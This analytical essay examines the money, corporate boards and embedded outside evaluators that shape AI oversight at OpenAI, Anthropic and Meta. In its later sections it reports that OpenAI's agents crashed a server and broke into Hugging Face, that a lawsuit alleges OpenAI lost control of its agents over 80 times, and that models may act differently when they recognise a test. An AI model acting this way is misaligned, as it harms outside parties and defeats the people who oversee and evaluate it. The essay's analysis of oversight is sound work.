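American election law gives donors several ways to spend. An ordinary *political action committee* (PAC) can give a candidate no more than $5,000 per election. A *super PAC* can raise and spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates, but it must name its donors and may not coordinate with the candidates it supports. Some non-profit groups can also campaign as long as politics isn't their main purpose, and they generally don't have to name their donors. If such a group gives to a super PAC, the public may see the group's name but not who gave it the money.

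Leading the Future is a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation. Its donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. By early 2026 it had raised more than $125 million, according to cainhillier.

On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit group that supports AI safeguards. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a group's total and the second is one company's gift. Both date from early in the election year, so they are minimums for the whole campaign.

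Both sides can use groups that don't have to name their donors. Public First Action is one, and Leading the Future works alongside another, Build American AI. Anthropic chose to announce its gift. The money supports rules that the company says it wants but that could also affect its competitors, so voters have as much reason to know about this gift as about Brockman's.

### Why a winning record proves little

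The AI groups are following the example of the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, was the biggest-spending industry PAC of the 2024 elections. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary that year, and she finished third. But Porter had been trailing in the polls, so it is unclear whether the advertisements caused her loss.

A PAC can also build an impressive record by choosing candidates who would have won anyway. In most election years, more than 90 percent of House members who seek re-election win. If a PAC backs 50 of them and 46 win, it can claim a 92 percent success rate even if it didn't change a single result. Donors who give to likely winners to gain access to them have similarly high success rates.

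In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House* (1994), the economist Steven Levitt compared elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so that differences in their appeal would matter less. He found that extra spending had a very small effect on the vote. His results may not apply to primaries, where voters often know little about the candidates and can't rely on party labels.

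Money can also affect laws without affecting any election. For example, a legislator might drop an AI bill because she fears a $10 million campaign against her. Comparing spending with election results would miss this effect, because she dropped the bill before anyone spent the money. Better evidence would come from legislators who changed their position after a threat, or from comparing similar legislators who did and didn't face one.

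### Fiefia's primary and the midterms

Doug Fiefia faced Republican primary voters four months after the White House called his AI safety bill, HB 286, "unfixable". On 23 June 2026 he beat Dan McCay, a sitting state senator, by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, Broadband Breakfast reports. He later won the seat.

The result shows that a Republican can sponsor AI regulation against the White House's wishes and still win a primary easily. It doesn't show that the bill helped him, because primary voters may have cared more about other issues or disliked his opponent. Spending is also unlikely to explain the result, because in a two-person race with a 39-point margin, the losing side would have had to win over nearly one in five voters to change the outcome.

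In November, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. In those states, opponents of an AI bill can no longer count on Republicans to block it, although Democrats can still disagree among themselves.

Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. This suggests that legislators can't safely ignore the subject. But the finding combines two issues, and someone worried about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion on testing frontier models. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War, so Democrats would probably have gained seats even if AI had not been an issue.

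The new majorities can control committees and issue subpoenas, but they can't override a presidential veto alone. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, supporters of an AI law would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

### Counting capture in news reports

Birhane and colleagues found their 249 instances of regulatory capture by checking 100 news articles against a list of 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings, political donations and officials moving into industry jobs. Two researchers read each article and agreed on its labels.

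The researchers had first labelled the articles separately. Their labels matched exactly on 21 articles, overlapped on 44 and had nothing in common on 35. Exact matches are hard to reach with 27 mechanisms to choose from, but no overlap on a third of the articles suggests that the categories leave a lot to judgement. The pairs discussed their disagreements and dropped labels they couldn't agree on, so the final list is more careful than the first attempt, though a different team could still have arrived at a very different total.

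The choice of articles also had a large effect on the counts. Lobbying came up in 40 percent of the 25 articles that the researchers had collected because they were about regulation and capture. It came up in only 3 percent of the other 75, which Reuters published around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Reporters may rarely treat lobbying as news because it is an everyday activity. The counts can't show how common each mechanism is outside the articles.

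Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to determine how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their online summary is less cautious and refers to the industry's "control of narrative and regulation". Their list also includes companies disregarding or misinterpreting laws such as those on copyright and privacy. Those can be serious offences, but a company can break a copyright law without having any influence over the people who enforce it.

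The study is more useful as a list of mechanisms to look for. It found the claim that regulation stifles innovation in 16 of the 100 articles and complaints about unclear or inconsistent rules in 7. The argument that lawmakers don't understand the technology was less common. Someone studying a single bill could check for each mechanism, then look for evidence this study could not provide of who asked for a change, who made it and whether the text would have been different without them.

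## Oversight inside the company

The American state laws give no official the power to stop a dangerous AI model, so that power lies mostly with people inside the company that made it. Some developers have set up bodies to check their own leaders. How close such a body comes to binding oversight depends on who appoints it, what it can see, what it can stop and who can remove it.

### OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

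OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the non-profit's directors kept control. They chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive, and investors couldn't remove them. Their duty was to the non-profit's mission of ensuring that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Their main weakness on paper was that they depended largely on the executives to tell them what was happening.

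On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he then resigned from the company.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Many also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within five days Altman was coming back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

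Nobody had used a legal power to remove OpenAI's directors. The directors could dismiss a chief executive, but they couldn't make employees stay or investors provide money, and the company could not have continued for long without either.

The employees wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Critics pointed out that Helen Toner, a policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had little experience of governing a company that size. But the other two who voted for the dismissal were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, so the board did not lack technical knowledge. The criticism of how the directors carried out their decision is more convincing. They gave Microsoft almost no warning, offered the staff no evidence and named two interim chief executives in three days.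 Sutskever publicly regretted his part and signed the employees' letter.

The directors and the company later gave different accounts of Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the events, and in March 2024 the company published a summary but not the full report. The firm found that trust had broken down and that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to dismiss him. In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information for years. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman gave it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times.

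In both accounts, the directors no longer trusted Altman. The accounts differ on whether that was reason enough to dismiss him. The loss of trust was a serious problem even if no model was unsafe at the time, because the board got most of its information from executives and could not have relied on a later assurance that a model was safe.

### What the attorneys general secured

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those in California and Delaware not to object. In May 2025, after talks with both, it announced that the non-profit would stay in control. Critics petitioned California to intervene anyway, and OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to Attorney General Rob Bonta that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations".

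The restructuring went through that October. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth $130 billion, about 26 percent of the new company. The foundation has control through a special class of shares, not through the size of its stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms.

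Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but the agreement uses the word "sole" only for appointing, so others may also have the power to remove them. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The agreement also promises the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. That right might cover training and internal testing, but the contract that defines it is not public.

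The committee's chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the same information as the board, but has no right to information that executives withhold from it. The Foundation can ask the company for staff and access to technology, and its view prevails if they disagree about what it reasonably needs.

The Foundation must tell the Attorney General before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. The agreement does not let him veto the change, but he can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. These terms make it much harder to drop than a voluntary commitment.

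Both states were concerned that the same people would run the Foundation and the company. The terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board, one of them the committee's chair. The chair, Zico Kolter, was the only such director until Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on 9 September 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts two such directors out of eleven. If all eleven vote, those two need the votes of four directors who also sit on the company's board to form a majority.

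In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, so he is not an obvious ally of management.

California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions he secured would ensure "safety will be prioritized". *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, called the result contrary to the charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal. The improvement is hard to dispute, because the first proposal would have ended the non-profit's control altogether.

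Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The verdict left OpenAI's restructuring in place but did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promises to donors.

### The safety committee and the Hugging Face break-in

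The trial produced the best public evidence of how the safety committee works. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony as an encouraging sign, but notes that outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed or why.

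The same update found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have been describing the committee's role.

The Hugging Face break-in tested this arrangement. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an internal board since 12 May 2026. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed a server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. The attack began that weekend, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The company has said that the committee is overseeing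 its investigation, but not whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the committee could hardly have known to stop the test.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued both OpenAI and the Foundation. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The 2025 agreement already promised his office quarterly meetings and timely information, but he had to use subpoenas, and he says OpenAI answered them with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

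No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said the company had published detailed reports and would keep working with Bonta's office.

The suit asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. The court could count many more violations if it found that OpenAI had misled individual customers. Bonta also wants the court to order the company to change its practices and surrender any profits from them, which could matter far more than the penalties.

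### Anthropic's trust and Meta's voting shares

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. A special class of shares lets them elect some of the company's directors. That number grew in stages, and by April 2026 the directors they had chosen made up a majority of the board.

Shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. Anthropic's original description of the trust says the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power, but gives no percentages. The company defended the clause as a failsafe for an untested arrangement. That is a fair reason, since trustees who choose their own successors could also make serious mistakes. The trust was in place when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, so the trustees either accepted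 the change or could not prevent it.

Meta has no comparable body. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, chairman and chief executive, holds most of a class of shares with ten votes each, while ordinary shares have one. If 14 percent of a company's shares carry ten votes, their owners cast 62 percent of all votes. Zuckerberg held about 61 percent of the votes, according to Meta's 2025 filings. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving all shares equal votes, but he can defeat these proposals on his own.

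| Question | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust | Meta's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The Foundation's board | The existing trustees | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most votes |
| What can it see? | What the company's board sees, through the committee's chair | Notice of some major decisions | Company records and management's reports |
| What can it stop? | Model releases, and other actions that affect safety | Nothing directly, but it elects most directors | In law, almost any company decision |
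| Who can remove it or cut its powers? | The Foundation's board, after notice to the Attorney General | A large supermajority of shareholders | Zuckerberg |

Critics often say that internal oversight bodies fail because whoever controls the company can replace their members. This criticism applies best to Meta, where Zuckerberg could vote out directors who overruled him at the next board election. But his control could also protect a safety decision that costs the company money, because impatient investors couldn't force him to release a model.

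The criticism explains events at OpenAI less well. The directors lost in 2023 even though nobody had the legal power to replace them. The more obvious weakness before the Hugging Face break-in was that warnings may never have reached the committee.

Suppose an oversight body has a 30 percent chance of learning about a dangerous model, an 80 percent chance of acting if it learns, and a 90 percent chance that its order survives pressure from the controllers. It would stop the model 22 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9). Complete protection from the controllers would raise that only to 24 percent. Investigators who doubled the body's chance of learning about the model would raise the figure to 43 percent. Protection would matter more if fear of dismissal also made members reluctant to act.

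### Outside evaluators with desks inside

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI.

Amodei compared the idea to government supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take away any authority held by METR, the evaluator Amodei named. This objection is right, and METR differs in this respect from bank supervisors, whom banks can't dismiss. SE Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

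The promise still went well beyond earlier practice. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

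Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it could still lose business if it wrote a harsh report.

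In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make an evaluator's job harder.

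OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The other two, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published their terms in some detail:

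| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of internal risk teams | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly challenge | Promised as ongoing |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Four months |
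| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected tests and safety documents | Its own report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models | Six weeks from early December |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve Transluce's team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It can take complaints directly to the Foundation's safety committee, which will receive the unredacted report.

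The strictest restriction on Apollo is that it can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can prove it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz, the blogger known as Zvi, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

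Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standard exists yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the company for setting different terms for each assessor. Different terms make sense for different tasks, but they make it hard for outsiders to compare the results.

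By early December METR had been inside Anthropic for about seven weeks, while Transluce's pilot at OpenAI was only due to begin. OpenAI can drop a critical assessor without breaking an agreement by letting the six-week pilot end and choosing someone else, although Transluce says the two organizations intend to follow up with a broader assessment in early 2027.

### Whether insiders know more and act faster

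Supporters of internal oversight say it adds knowledge and speed that outside overseers lack. There is a strong case that overseers need access to the company to gain this knowledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so evaluators need to see them in ordinary use inside the company.

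A short visit is a poor substitute for continuing oversight inside the company. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated the break-in for METR and Redwood Research had six days on site. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If the researchers had divided these among themselves and each read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each one. The researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the results were often wrong or overconfident.

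But overseers inside a company may still not know what it is doing. It is unclear, for example, what OpenAI's safety committee knew. METR may be better placed at Anthropic, since it has people there full time who can look for problems themselves.

The claim about speed has some support. Kolter's committee could ask for a delay before a model's release, while Bonta sued four months after the break-in and still has to persuade a judge. But outsiders can also act quickly if the law lets them, as the federal government did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic's models. The ability to act quickly also doesn't show that a committee uses it well. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish when and how Kolter's committee delayed models, which would let outsiders check whether the delays led to better safeguards or only to later releases.
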